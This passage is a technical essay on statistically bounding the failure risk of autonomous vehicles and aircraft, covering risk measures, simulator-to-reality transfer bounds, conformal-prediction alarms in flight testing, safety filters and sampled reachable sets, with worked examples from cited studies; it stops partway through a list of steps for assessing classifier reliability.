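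Zhao and colleagues' lane-change data illustrate how much can depend on the choice of curve. They found that an exponential distribution and a Pareto distribution, which has more extreme values, fitted the inverse of the time to collision almost equally well, and chose the exponential one for simplicity. If the two curves have the same mean and the Pareto curve has a shape parameter of 0.1, both put about 13% of situations beyond twice the mean. Beyond ten times the mean, the exponential curve puts 0.0045% and the Pareto curve 0.057%, more than 12 times as much. If crashes happen only beyond ten times the mean, the estimated crash probability differs by the same factor. A sample of 1,000 lane changes would probably contain no situation that extreme under either curve.

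With importance sampling, an engineer can reuse the completed runs to check how much the estimated failure probability depends on the traffic model D. The engineer replaces D with another plausible traffic model D′ and recomputes the weights as D′(x)/Q(x). If the estimate changes by a factor of 12, the traffic data are too weak to support the claimed probability. The new estimate is reliable only if the sampler also covers the situations that are more common under D′.

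O'Kelly and colleagues point out that their search still finds dangerous situations when the traffic model is inaccurate, and developers can examine and fix those without knowing exactly how common they are. Giving the simulated runs new weights cannot correct a simulator that draws unrealistic images or gets the braking wrong, because the runs themselves would have the wrong outcome. Bounding that error requires runs of the real system, as in the tests of a model racing car.

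## A model racing car: measuring how badly a controller fails

If engineers only count crashes, a car that passes a wall at a centimetre looks as successful as one that passes at half a metre. By recording the distance, they can measure how close the controller came to failing and ask how much worse it might do outside the simulator. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues did both in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) for an F1/10 car, a small self-driving racing car that must get through a corridor with right-angled turns.

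The car carries a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. A neural network takes in 21 of these distances and returns a steering command. The command moves the car, which changes the next lidar reading, so the system is a closed loop. A small steering error can grow into a large one later, so testing the network on separate lidar scans would not establish whether the car hits a wall. The loop is also stochastic, because the starting position and the sensor noise vary at random between runs.

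### The robustness value of a run

Let d(t) be the car's distance to the nearest wall at time t, and let m be the smallest distance allowed. The robustness value of a run is its smallest margin:

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − m)

Suppose m is 30 centimetres, measured from the centre of the car. A run whose closest approach is 55 centimetres has a robustness value of 25, and one whose closest approach is 24 centimetres has a value of −6. The value is positive if the car met the specification and negative if it did not.

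If a run has a robustness value of 25 centimetres, any other path that stays within 25 centimetres of it at every moment is safe too. This makes it possible to transfer results from one simulator to another.

Risk measures apply to quantities for which higher numbers are worse, so Cleaveland and colleagues use Z = −ρ. Negative numbers are therefore good in all the risk figures below.

### Requirements that involve time

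A minimum distance is easy to write down, but many tasks involve deadlines or a sequence of steps. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. It combines simple comparisons with words such as "and", "not", "always" and "eventually within 30 seconds", and a rule for each word turns a recorded run into a robustness value:

- A comparison such as "d is at most 40" has the value 40 − d.
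- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over the stated period, and "eventually" takes the largest.

*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery robot that must visit two regions in order, each within a time limit, and stay out of two others. Of six possible paths, one cuts through a forbidden region and has a value of −0.15, one barely misses the region and has a value of 0.01, and the other four have values of 0.25. A yes-or-no check would rate the five paths with positive values as equally good. For complicated formulas, the calculated value can understate the true margin but never overstate it.

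The second case in the study by Cleaveland and colleagues is an underwater vehicle that inspects a seabed pipeline with sonar. The sonar works best within a certain range of distances from the pipe. The vehicle may leave this range briefly, for example to avoid an obstacle. The formula requires that whenever the distance exceeds the upper limit, it returns to or below that limit within a set time, and likewise for the lower limit.

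"If A then B" is the same as "not A, or B", so the rules above are enough to score a run. Suppose the range is 20 to 40 metres and the time limit is 30 seconds. For the upper limit, the rules take the vehicle's smallest distance in each 30-second window, subtract it from 40, and keep the lowest result. A vehicle that starts at a distance of 35 metres, drifts out to 46 and returns to 35 within 20 seconds, then stays there, has a robustness value of 5, because every window contains a moment at 35 metres. If it stays at 43 metres for a minute, the value is −3.

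### Two ways to summarise the bad runs

Each run now yields a score, with higher scores for worse runs, so a controller has a distribution of scores. The average is a poor summary for safety because a few crashes may barely change it if most runs go well. Value-at-risk is the score that a run does not exceed with a chosen probability β. Conditional value-at-risk is the average score of the worst 1−β of runs.

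Suppose ten runs through the corridor have robustness values of 42, 38, 35, 31, 28, 24, 19, 15, 6 and −20 centimetres. The costs are the same numbers with the signs reversed, and their average is −21.8, which looks safe. The two risk measures are less reassuring:

| Level β | Value-at-risk | Conditional value-at-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −15 | 7 |
| 90% | −6 | 20 |

At the 80% level, value-at-risk is the eighth-lowest cost, −15, because eight of the ten runs had that cost or less. Conditional value-at-risk is the average of the other two costs, −6 and 20, so it depends on how bad the worst runs are. If the worst run had a cost of 30 instead of 20, conditional value-at-risk would rise from 7 to 12, but value-at-risk would not change.

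The general formula also covers tails that do not contain a whole number of runs:

CVaR_β(Z) = min over a of [a + E(max(Z − a, 0)) / (1−β)]

In the example, the minimum is at a = −15. Two runs exceed this cost, by 9 and 35. Counting the other eight as zero, the average excess over all ten runs is 4.4. Dividing by 0.2 gives 22, and −15 + 22 is again 7.

If the 90% value-at-risk is negative, the probability θ that a run violates the specification is at most 10%. A negative conditional value-at-risk is a stronger result, but it still allows some crashes if the other runs in the tail satisfy the specification by a large enough margin.

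### How many runs value-at-risk needs

Ten runs say little about the true distribution, so an engineer needs an upper bound that allows for sampling error. Cleaveland and colleagues sort the N observed costs and read off a slightly higher quantile than the one they want. With confidence 1−δ, the true value-at-risk at level β is at most the sample quantile at level β + c, where

c = √( ln(π²N² / 3δ) / (2N) )

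For 50,000 runs and 95% confidence, c is about 0.016. The bound on the 90% value-at-risk is therefore the 91.6% quantile, which is the 45,804th of the 50,000 sorted costs.

This formula comes from *Qualitative Multi-Armed Bandits* (Szörényi, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2015), which studies programs that decide after every sample whether to continue. The paper extends a known limit on how far a sample's cumulative distribution can stray from the true one, so that the limit holds for every sample size at once. The bound therefore remains valid even if an engineer stops the test early because of the results, but it requires a larger correction. Lindemann and colleagues use a version for a sample size fixed in advance, whose correction for 50,000 runs is only 0.006.

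Both versions apply the same correction to every quantile. This is wasteful at the extremes, where the sample distribution is much more accurate. An exact bound works with the rank of a single observation instead. The highest of N costs is below the true 99.9% value-at-risk only if all N runs are. By the zero-failure formula for road tests, the chance of that is below 5% with 2,995 runs. Conformal prediction, which sets alarm thresholds from past errors, also relies on ranks. The table compares the three bounds at 95% confidence:

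| Bound | Quantile to read for the 90% level, with 50,000 runs | Runs needed for any bound at the 99.9% level |
|---|---|---|
| Valid for all sample sizes at once | 91.6% | about 19 million |
| Valid for one fixed sample size | 90.6% | about 1.8 million |
| Exact, from ranks | 90.2% | 2,995 |

The choice hardly matters at the 90% level, but it can determine whether a test is feasible at the levels safety engineers care about. With 2,995 runs, the bound is the highest cost observed, so it may be loose. It is negative if no run failed.

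### A conflict in the bound on conditional value-at-risk

For the second measure, Cleaveland and colleagues use a 2019 theorem by Thomas and Learned-Miller, but the formula they print does not match their own definition. They define β as the level, so β = 0.9 refers to the worst 10% of runs. The original theorem uses α for the share of runs in the tail, so the same case has α = 0.1. They copied the formula with β in place of α. As printed, the formula with β = 0.9 bounds the average of the worst 90% of runs.

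The error can make an unsafe controller look safe. For the ten runs above, with β = 0.8 and no allowance for sampling error, the printed formula gives −17.25, the average of the eight worst costs, instead of the correct 7. The mistake probably affects only the text, because every conditional value-at-risk in the results is higher than the matching value-at-risk, while an average over the worst 90% of runs would normally be lower.

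Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, rewrite the theorem in a form that is easier to interpret. Let α be the tail share, b the highest cost that can occur, and ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)). If ε is smaller than α, then with confidence 1−δ

CVaR ≤ (ε/α) × b + (1 − ε/α) × (average of the worst α−ε of the observed runs)

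With 50,000 runs, 95% confidence and α = 0.1, the bound gives 5.5% of the weight to b, the highest possible cost, and 94.5% to the average cost of the worst 9.45% of runs. This amounts to assuming that the sample missed some bad runs and that each of them had cost b.

The engineer therefore has to know b. The original paper claimed that the upper bound did not depend on b, an error that Thomas (2020) corrected in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. The engineer can obtain b by capping the cost, so that every run beyond some level counts as equally bad. Lindemann and colleagues argue that this is rarely a problem because such runs have already failed. But capping also discards information about severity, which this measure is meant to capture. Without a known b, the engineer must assume that very high costs are sufficiently rare. *Concentration bounds for empirical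 conditional value-at-risk* (2018) points out that value-at-risk needs no such assumption. One enormous cost in a million runs can dominate an average but barely moves a quantile.

### Six controllers and three lidar models

Cleaveland and colleagues trained six controllers by reinforcement learning, with a large penalty for hitting a wall. They used two training algorithms and networks with two layers of 64 or 128 neurons. An earlier project with the same kind of car had found that a controller proved safe in simulation can still perform poorly in reality. One known cause is that laser beams bounce off shiny surfaces, so the lidar measures far more open space than there is.

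They therefore tested each controller with three models of the lidar. The first, from the training simulator, returns the true distances with a little noise. The second drops five randomly chosen beams for the whole run to crudely imitate reflections. The third is a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained on recordings from the real car, that produces a plausible scan for any position in the corridor.

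The study used recordings from the real car to check how realistic the lidar models were, not to estimate risk. It compared the steering commands that each controller gave for simulated and real scans, using Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. The distance was 0.9 to 2.4 for the GAN and 2.0 to 7.6 for the training simulator. Dropping beams brought the commands hardly any closer to the real ones. Even with the GAN, controller 5's commands looked quite different from those it gave for real scans.

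With 50,000 runs for each combination, a 90% level and 95% confidence, the risks were as follows:

| Controller | Value-at-risk: training simulator | Dropped beams | GAN | Conditional value-at-risk: training simulator | Dropped beams | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0907 | 0.1113 | 0.1222 | −0.0802 | 0.1518 | 0.1666 |
| 2 | −0.0589 | 0.0840 | 0.0853 | −0.0436 | 0.1259 | 0.1213 |
| 3 | −0.0366 | 0.1649 | 0.1188 | −0.0303 | 0.2008 | 0.1840 |
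| 4 | −0.0905 | 0.0263 | 0.1060 | −0.0791 | 0.1064 | 0.1521 |
| 5 | −0.0668 | 0.0413 | 0.0801 | −0.0562 | 0.0945 | 0.1059 |
| 6 | −0.0498 | 0.0300 | 0.0545 | −0.0435 | 0.0782 | 0.1032 |

If the unit is metres, as in the paper's example of a robustness value, controller 4 stays at least 9 centimetres inside the limit in 90% of runs on the training simulator. All six controllers look safe there, and none does on the other two models. A positive upper bound shows only that the data don't support a violation probability of 10% or less. But with so many runs, the bound is close to the estimate, and the paper's sample paths show cars running into walls.

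Even the results on the training simulator are weak as safety claims, because a 90% level permits a violation in one run out of ten. If none of the same 50,000 runs had failed, they could have supported an upper bound of about 0.00006 on the violation probability, but the paper does not give the number of failures.

The training simulator was also a poor guide to choosing a controller. By value-at-risk, controller 1 was the best of the six on the training simulator and the worst with the GAN, while controller 6 rose from fifth place to first. The dropped-beam model predicted the GAN results better, especially by conditional value-at-risk. By value-at-risk, controller 4 was the best with dropped beams but only fourth with the GAN. By conditional value-at-risk, it already ranked behind controllers 5 and 6 with dropped beams, which suggests that its rare bad runs were an early sign of its worse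 ranking with the GAN. The dropped-beam and GAN rankings by conditional value-at-risk differ only in the order of controllers 2 and 4. Six controllers are too few to show that this pattern is general.

### Adding the difference between two simulators

The table compares controllers on models that engineers can run as often as they like. For the real system, they would prefer to calculate a limit on the additional risk. Suppose the simulated and the real car start in the same place and meet the same random disturbances, and their paths never differ by more than Δ. The real car's distance to the wall can then be at most Δ smaller than the simulated car's. Its cost is at most Δ higher in every run, and so

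risk on the real system ≤ risk in the simulator + Δ

This holds for both risk measures. If a car has a simulated risk of −30 centimetres and Δ is 10 centimetres, its real risk is at most −20 centimetres.

Δ is hard to find. One way is to calculate how quickly a small difference can grow, using limits on how strongly the car and the network respond to changes in their inputs. These limits are often very cautious. If each time step can increase the gap by 5% and add a millimetre, the gap could reach 2.6 metres after 100 steps. If the controller instead corrects disturbances, and each step shrinks the gap by 5% before adding a millimetre, the gap never exceeds 2 centimetres. Cleaveland and colleagues prove a similar result for systems with this kind of stability, but it is hard to show that a car steered by a neural network has it.

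In the experiments, they instead measured Δ by running the dropped-beam and GAN models 5,000 times from the same starting positions and taking the largest difference between the two paths. Δ was between 2.6 and 2.9 for the six controllers, which led to risk bounds of 2.7 to 3.0. The theorem requires a Δ that holds for every possible run, but the largest of 5,000 differences covers all but about 0.06% of runs, with 95% confidence.

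A second theorem treats the difference as random and adds its risk rather than its maximum. This reduced the bounds to between 0.8 and 2.5. The theorem requires a risk measure for which the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks. The paper applies it to conditional value-at-risk, which has this property, and also to value-at-risk, which does not, as the paper's appendix states.

The theorem's bound can be too low. Suppose the simulated cost is 0.5 in 6% of runs and −0.1 in the rest, so its 90% value-at-risk is −0.1. In a different 6% of runs, the real car's path differs from the simulated one by 1, and in the rest the paths are identical, so the 90% value-at-risk of the difference is 0. The theorem would give a bound of −0.1, but the real car could fail in 12% of runs, with a 90% value-at-risk of 0.5. Using the 95% value-at-risk for both quantities would avoid the problem, because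 the two 5% tails can together cover at most 10% of runs.

All the bounds were above the risks measured with the GAN, which were 0.05 to 0.18, so the experiment gave no sign that the bounds were too low. But they could not certify safety, because the risks with dropped beams were already positive and adding Δ can only increase them. Starting from the training simulator would have helped only if Δ was below 9 centimetres. The bounds were high partly because Δ counts every difference between the paths at a given moment. If a car is a metre further along the corridor, Δ is large even if the car is no closer to a wall.

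The theorem also implies that if one controller's simulated risk is at least 2Δ lower than another's, its risk on the real system will also be lower. With dropped beams, the largest gap in value-at-risk between any two controllers was 0.14, while 2Δ was above 5. The agreement between the rankings is therefore an experimental finding and does not follow from the theorem.

### The underwater vehicle

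The nominal model of the underwater vehicle is a simplified, partly linear one that runs quickly. In place of the real vehicle, Cleaveland and colleagues used a detailed physics engine that works in real time, so each three-minute run takes three minutes. They trained four controllers with different safe ranges in the reward, and tested each in 5,000 runs of the simple model and 300 of the physics engine. The last column adds the conditional value-at-risk of the path difference, which the second theorem permits:

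| Controller's safety range | Value-at-risk: simple model | Physics engine | Conditional value-at-risk: simple model | Physics engine | Bound for the physics engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10.1 | −7.9 | −7.0 | −4.4 | 13.0 |
| 15 | −1.9 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 13.1 | 43.1 |
| 30 | −8.3 | −6.0 | −5.3 | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| 50 | −10.1 | −8.4 | −7.4 | −5.5 | 16.2 |

Here the simple model was a better guide. The four controllers rank in the same order on both models by conditional value-at-risk, and only the best two swap places by value-at-risk. The controller with range 30 shows why both measures are worth computing. On the physics engine, its value-at-risk is well below zero, but its conditional value-at-risk is 8.8, so a small share of its runs must have gone far outside the permitted range.

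The figures for the physics engine are best treated as estimates without a guarantee. With 300 runs, the correction c is 0.161, so the bound on the 90% value-at-risk would require the 106% quantile, which does not exist. The exact method would still work, using about the 93% quantile. For the conditional measure, the highest possible cost b would receive 71% of the weight. Even if b were zero, so that no run could fail, the bound for the controller with range 10 would be at least about −2.3, but the table lists −4.4.

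The transfer bounds were again valid but too loose. They were all positive, even for the two controllers that did well by both measures on the physics engine.

### Comparing outcomes instead of paths

Cleaveland and colleagues point out a more basic limitation of measuring path differences. It requires pairs of runs with identical random disturbances. Two simulators can provide such pairs, but a simulator and a real car generally cannot. And anyone with enough runs of the real system can compute its risk directly.

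Pariente and Indelman's bound doesn't need pairs, because it compares the distributions of costs. Suppose that, for every cost level, the share of runs at or below that level is at most ε lower on the real system than in the simulator. Then the earlier formula applies with this ε, and with the simulator's true tail average instead of the sample average. If α is 10% and ε is 2%, the bound gives 20% of the weight to the highest possible cost and 80% to the average of the worst 8% of simulated runs. If that average is −9 centimetres and the highest possible cost is 30 centimetres, the bound is 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 9 = −1.2 centimetres, just enough to support a claim that the worst tenth of real runs is safe on average. A car being a metre further along the corridor no longer affects the result. But if ε reaches 10%, the bound is the highest possible cost.

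An engineer still has to justify the 2%. Estimating the real distribution of costs to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,700 real runs. With that many, the engineer could apply the sample bound directly to the real runs and skip the simulator. The simulator saves real runs only if an ε measured for one controller also holds for others, and the racing-car results suggest that it may not. From the training simulator to the GAN, value-at-risk rose by 0.10 for controller 6 and 0.21 for controller 1, although both were networks of the same size, trained in the same simulator.

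## Alarms in flight testing: guarantees from calibration data

The risk figures for the racing car summarise how a controller performed in tests. Engineers can also use test runs to set an alarm that monitors the system in operation, and to bound how often the alarm will fail to sound. Such an alarm could help test pilots, who fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose handling is known only roughly. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes one and tests it in simulation. It uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from the ranks of earlier scores.

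### What the monitor predicts

The manoeuvre is a rudder doublet, in which the pilot commands the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. A run counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity. For each run, the simulator draws the aircraft's handling parameters at random from a known range, so the same commands can be harmless in one aircraft and unsafe in another.

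The monitor has to warn the pilot 0.25 seconds before the limit. It repeats four steps throughout the flight:

1. It takes the last three readings, 0.05 seconds apart, of six quantities: the sideslip angle (between the nose and the direction of travel), the roll rate, the yaw rate, the sideways acceleration and the positions of two control surfaces.
2. A linear formula, fitted to safe runs, predicts these six quantities 0.25 seconds ahead.
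3. The monitor computes a score, which is the squared distance from this prediction to the nearest example from an unsafe run, minus the squared distance to the nearest example from a safe run. A low score means that the flight resembles earlier failures.
4. It sounds the alarm if the score is at or below a threshold.

Feldman and colleagues want a method that works even when nobody can check the safety property in flight, for example because it requires a slow structural analysis. They therefore use a score that needs only examples that someone labelled afterwards, although it would be simpler to check whether the predicted acceleration exceeds 0.5 g.

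### How ranks produce a guarantee

To set the threshold, the researchers simulated flights until 50 had become unsafe. For each unsafe flight, they took the moment 0.25 seconds before failure and scored it against the other 49 and the safe runs, which gave 50 calibration scores.

The guarantee assumes that these scores and the score of a new unsafe flight are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are also exchangeable, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

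Suppose there are N calibration scores and no ties. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the N+1 ranks, so it is at or below the k-th lowest calibration score with probability k/(N+1). To miss at most a share ε of unsafe flights, the engineer sets the threshold at rank

k = (N+1)(1−ε), rounded up to a whole number

With 50 scores and a target of 10%, k is 46. The monitor misses a new unsafe flight only if the flight's score ranks 47th to 51st among the 51 scores, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%. This calculation does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or the accuracy of the prediction formula.

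Unlike this scheme, the flight monitor compares a new flight with all 50 unsafe examples but each calibration run with only the other 49. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, prove that the guarantee still holds. Adding the new flight to the examples could only lower the calibration scores, so leaving it out keeps the threshold at least as high, and the alarm sounds at least as often. They also show that the excess is limited. For a 10% target and 50 unsafe runs, the alarm catches between 90% and 94% of unsafe flights on average.

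The monitor also shows the pilot a p-value, a number between 0 and 1. If 14 of the 50 calibration scores are at least as high as the current one, the p-value is 15/51, or 0.29. The alarm sounds when the p-value reaches ε. The p-value reflects only where the current score ranks among scores from past failures, though a pilot could easily misread 0.29 as the probability of exceeding the limit.

### The lowest miss rate that N runs can support

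The highest threshold available from N calibration scores is the highest score, at rank N. A new unsafe flight exceeds it with probability 1/(N+1), so 50 runs cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/51, or about 2%. For a target of 1%, the formula gives a rank of 51, but there are only 50 scores, so the only safe choice is to sound the alarm all the time.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows that sounding some alarms at random lowers the miss rate but adds false alarms. A system that sounds the alarm in a random half of cases, whatever the score, halves its miss rate but also gives false alarms in at least half of all safe cases. Any rule based only on ranks must have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (N+1)ε, where N is the number of unsafe runs and ε is the target miss rate. With 50 unsafe runs, that minimum is 49% for a target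 miss rate of 1% and 95% for a target of 0.1%.

### Misses and false alarms in tests

Feldman, Harp and colleagues calibrated the flight monitor ten times, each time with 50 new unsafe runs, and tested it on 500 flights. They report the miss and false-alarm rates only as curves. The average miss rate stayed below the target throughout. The monitor gave fewer false alarms than versions that skipped the prediction step or used only the current acceleration. It did not beat a score built from the predicted acceleration, which directly uses the 0.5 g limit.

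The miss rate of that last version appeared slightly above the target. The researchers attribute this to the small number of calibrations, which is plausible. For a 10% target, the true miss rate varies between calibrations with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so the average over ten calibrations can easily be a percentage point too high.

Luo and colleagues give figures for two other alarms. One warned when a robot was about to fail to pick up an object. With a 5% target, it missed 5% of failures and gave false alarms in 11% of successful attempts; with a 10% target, these rates were 10% and 4%. The other warned drivers when another vehicle would come too close, and its false-alarm rate was well below 1% on one of two driving datasets.

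When random numbers replaced the robot's score, the miss rate still met the target, but 90% to 95% of successful attempts triggered an alarm. The conformal guarantee therefore does not show that an alarm is useful, so engineers have to measure false alarms separately.

Even an alarm that sounds in time may not prevent the accident. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues tested this with a simulated quadcopter that crashed into obstacles in 52% of runs. With a 10% target, at most 5.2% of runs should crash without a warning. When the alarm handed control to a backup program that steered towards earlier safe paths, 14% of 50 test runs still crashed. When the flight controller instead treated the whole alarm region as an obstacle, 32% crashed, concentrated near the corners of the real obstacles. The drone avoided the known failures but had others that were not in the calibration data.

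A 0.25-second warning also gives a pilot about as long as an ordinary human reaction time. An engineer could choose a longer warning time, but the monitor would then have to predict further ahead, which would probably cause more false alarms.

### Three guarantees that are easy to confuse

"The alarm misses at most 1% of failures" can mean three different things:

| Guarantee | What it promises | Unsafe runs needed for a 1% miss rate |
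|---|---|---|
| Average over calibration sets | If many teams each calibrated an alarm and met one new failure, at most 1% of them would miss it | 99 |
| Calibration set in hand | This particular alarm misses at most 1% of future failures, with 95% confidence | 299 |
| Particular situation | The alarm misses at most 1% of failures in this aircraft, or in this weather | No number is enough in general |

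The rank argument proves only the average guarantee. It treats both the calibration set and the new failure as random, but an engineer has one calibration set and uses it for every flight.

Another rank calculation shows how far this alarm's coverage, the share of future failures it catches, may be from the average. If the scores are independent and vary continuously, replacing each with its percentile in the true distribution gives N random numbers uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage is the k-th smallest of these numbers, so it follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and N+1−k. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) proves that, as the test grows, the measured coverage converges to a value drawn from this distribution.

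With N = 1,000 and a 1% target, k is 991. Coverage averages 99.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. The true miss rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.6% in 90% of calibration sets, and it is above 1% in 46% of all sets. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that this alarm meets the target needs rank 996 instead. The alarm then misses at most four calibration failures, and the average miss rate falls to 0.5%. The Clopper–Pearson bound from road testing gives the same rule.

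Luo and colleagues use a general inequality to argue that the guarantee for a single calibration set requires on the order of 1/ε² unsafe examples, which would be about 600 for a 5% target at 95% confidence. The rank calculation shows that 59 are enough, compared with 19 for the average guarantee. The single-set guarantee therefore requires about three times as many examples as the average guarantee, and this ratio does not grow as the target becomes stricter.

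These calculations require a score that the engineer fixed before seeing the calibration runs, but the flight monitor uses its unsafe runs both as examples and for calibration. The Beta distribution is therefore only a rough guide to its coverage. In simulations with 30 to 120 unsafe examples, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues found that the coverage of such alarms usually stayed close to the target.

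### Why no method can promise 99% in every situation

Suppose 95% of failures happen in dry weather, where an alarm misses 0.5% of them, and 5% happen in rain, where it misses 10.5%. The overall miss rate is 1%, so the alarm meets a 1% target even though it does badly in rain.

The flight monitor has a version of this problem. In the simulation, the handling parameters fully determine how the manoeuvre goes, so repeating it in the same aircraft gives the same result, and a monitor that misses a failure once will miss it every time. A 10% miss rate means that the monitor fails for one in ten of the unsafe aircraft in the simulated range. The pilot is flying only one of these aircraft and cannot tell from the guarantee whether the monitor fails for that one.

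*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that when situations vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee 99% coverage in each one without assumptions about the distribution. The calibration set almost certainly contains no aircraft that matches a given combination of handling parameters exactly. If failures had completely different scores in a tiny neighbourhood of that combination, and nothing else changed, the calibration data would almost certainly look the same, so the method would choose the same threshold. For the guarantee to hold whatever scores failures have there, the method would have to sound the alarm at nearly every possible score.

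Engineers can get a weaker form of this guarantee by dividing situations into a few groups and calibrating an alarm for each. A 1% target in both dry weather and rain requires 99 unsafe runs in each condition, or 198 in total, and 20 groups require 1,980. Alternatively, engineers can assume that similar aircraft behave similarly, but then the guarantee depends on that assumption.

### Certifying a filter from sampled starts

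A safety filter goes further than an alarm by switching from the ordinary controller to a backup controller when the next step looks dangerous. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025), a neural network estimates the margin by which the backup controller would stay safe, starting from a given state. This estimate can be too optimistic, so the researchers ran the backup controller from 10,000 states, recorded how much the network overestimated each margin, and used a high quantile of these errors as a correction. The filter switches when the estimate minus the correction is zero or less.

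They tested five such filters in a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with oncoming traffic. The ordinary controller, which ignores other cars, collided or left the road in 46% of 50 runs. With the filters, the rate was between 2% and 22%. The worst filter had the largest correction. It switched to the backup controller so early that the backup had to start from states it had rarely met in training, so the extra caution probably made the filter less safe. An ensemble that chose the most confident of the five filters at each step had a rate of 4%. That is one more violation than the best single filter had, which is too small a difference to rank the two from 50 runs.

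The correction also changes which states the car visits, so these states are no longer exchangeable with the calibration states. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge this and add a second stage. They fix the complete policy, run it from N new random starting states and count the k runs with a violation. They prove that the probability of a safe run follows a Beta distribution with parameters N−k and k+1.

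This cannot be literally true, because for a fixed policy and a fixed distribution of starting states, the probability of a safe run is a single unknown number. In the alarm example, coverage varied because the threshold did. The engineer chose the rank in advance, and the score at that rank differed between calibration sets. Here the threshold is always a margin of zero, and the number of violations varies instead. The conformal result requires an error rate chosen beforehand, but the proof applies it with an error rate of (k+1)/(N+1), which is known only after the violations are counted.

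The mistake matters if someone uses the formulas as printed. The proof gives (N−k)/(N+1) as a lower bound on the safety probability. If the true probability is 95% and N is 100, this bound is too high whenever there are four violations or fewer, which happens in 44% of such tests. The formula is below the true probability only on average.

The Beta curve is still useful as a confidence statement, because its 5% quantile is exactly the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the safety probability q at 95% confidence. The ensemble had two violations in 50 runs, which gives a bound of 88%. The curve is also an engineer's Bayesian posterior for q if the prior is proportional to 1/q, which favours unsafe policies. A uniform prior gives nearly the same curve when N is large.

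### What sampled reachable sets leave out

Engineers also use sampled runs to estimate a system's reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at a given time, for any permitted starting state. Sampling methods simulate runs from many starting states and draw a shape around the end points, often with a guarantee that the shape misses at most a small share of future runs. But suppose a drone ends up 50 metres off course in one run out of 10,000. A shape that covers 99.9% of runs can leave out that place, and a planner who sends another aircraft there will believe the space is free.

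Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, calculate how many samples it takes to rule out such gaps. They require every point of the true set to lie within a distance r of the estimated set, and the reverse. Let n be the number of state variables, R the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set, T the duration, and L a limit on how fast nearby paths can separate. If

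N < (e^(LT) R / r)ⁿ × ln(1/2δ) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

then every method based on N independent samples has a more than δ chance of failing on at least one system of the kind they consider. With R ten times r, LT = 1 and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 210 samples for two state variables, 7.3 million for six and 250 billion for ten. For six variables, doubling the duration multiplies the requirement by another 400.

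This is a worst case, and a given system may be easier. The researchers therefore also simulated robot arms with two to four joints. They compared random starts with a search that looks for starts leading to unexplored end points, to which the theorem does not apply. The factors below follow from the slopes they fitted:

| State variables | Increase in samples needed to halve the error, random starts | With a targeted search |
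|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 times | 7 times |
| 6 | 27 times | 13 times |
| 8 | 65 times | 23 times |

Bounding the probability of a miss takes far fewer samples, because the number needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables. The conformal guarantee is enough for an engineer who can accept a 1% chance that the system leaves the shape, but not for someone who needs to know that the system can never reach a particular place.

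### From one miss in a hundred to one in a million

Conformal alarms are practical at miss rates near 1% because a simulator can produce the few hundred unsafe runs they need. For a miss rate of 10⁻⁶, the same formulas require 999,999 unsafe runs for the average guarantee and about 3 million for 95% confidence in one particular alarm. If one simulated flight in 100 becomes unsafe, producing a million unsafe runs takes about 100 million flights.

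If failures are rare, even a moderately good alarm can make unwarned failures very rare. For example, if one flight in 10,000 becomes unsafe and the alarm misses 1% of those, only one flight in a million fails without warning. But collecting the 99 unsafe runs needed for calibration then takes about a million flights. In general, if a flight becomes unsafe with probability β and the alarm's miss rate is ε, the engineer needs about 1/(εβ) flights, which is the average number of flights per unwarned failure.

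Importance sampling could produce unsafe runs faster. Luo and colleagues point out that calibration data can contain a much higher proportion of unsafe runs than normal operation does, because the threshold depends only on the unsafe runs. The different kinds of failure must still appear in their natural proportions. A sampler that over-represents one kind breaks exchangeability, and the engineer then has to weight the calibration scores to correct for it.

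## From a classifier's errors to a vehicle's failures

Predicting how often a classifier will be wrong in use, like calibrating an alarm, requires failures to appear in their natural proportions. The prediction depends on the operational profile, the distribution of inputs the classifier will receive. An error can cause harm only when the rest of the vehicle acts on it, so engineers also have to work out which errors lead to accidents.

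*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that covers both tasks. The group, centred on the University of Liverpool, tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle and a physical ground vehicle.

### Four steps from cells to an error rate

The method estimates θ, here the probability that the classifier gives a wrong answer, in four steps:

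1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell have the same correct answer. The researchers measure the smallest distance between two data points with different labels and make the cells smaller than that.
2. Estimate qᵢ, the probability that an input falls in cell i under the operational profile.
3. Estimate eᵢ, the rate of wrong answers within cell i, by running the classifier on random inputs from the cell. If the data in a cell have conflicting labels, the method counts every answer there as wrong.
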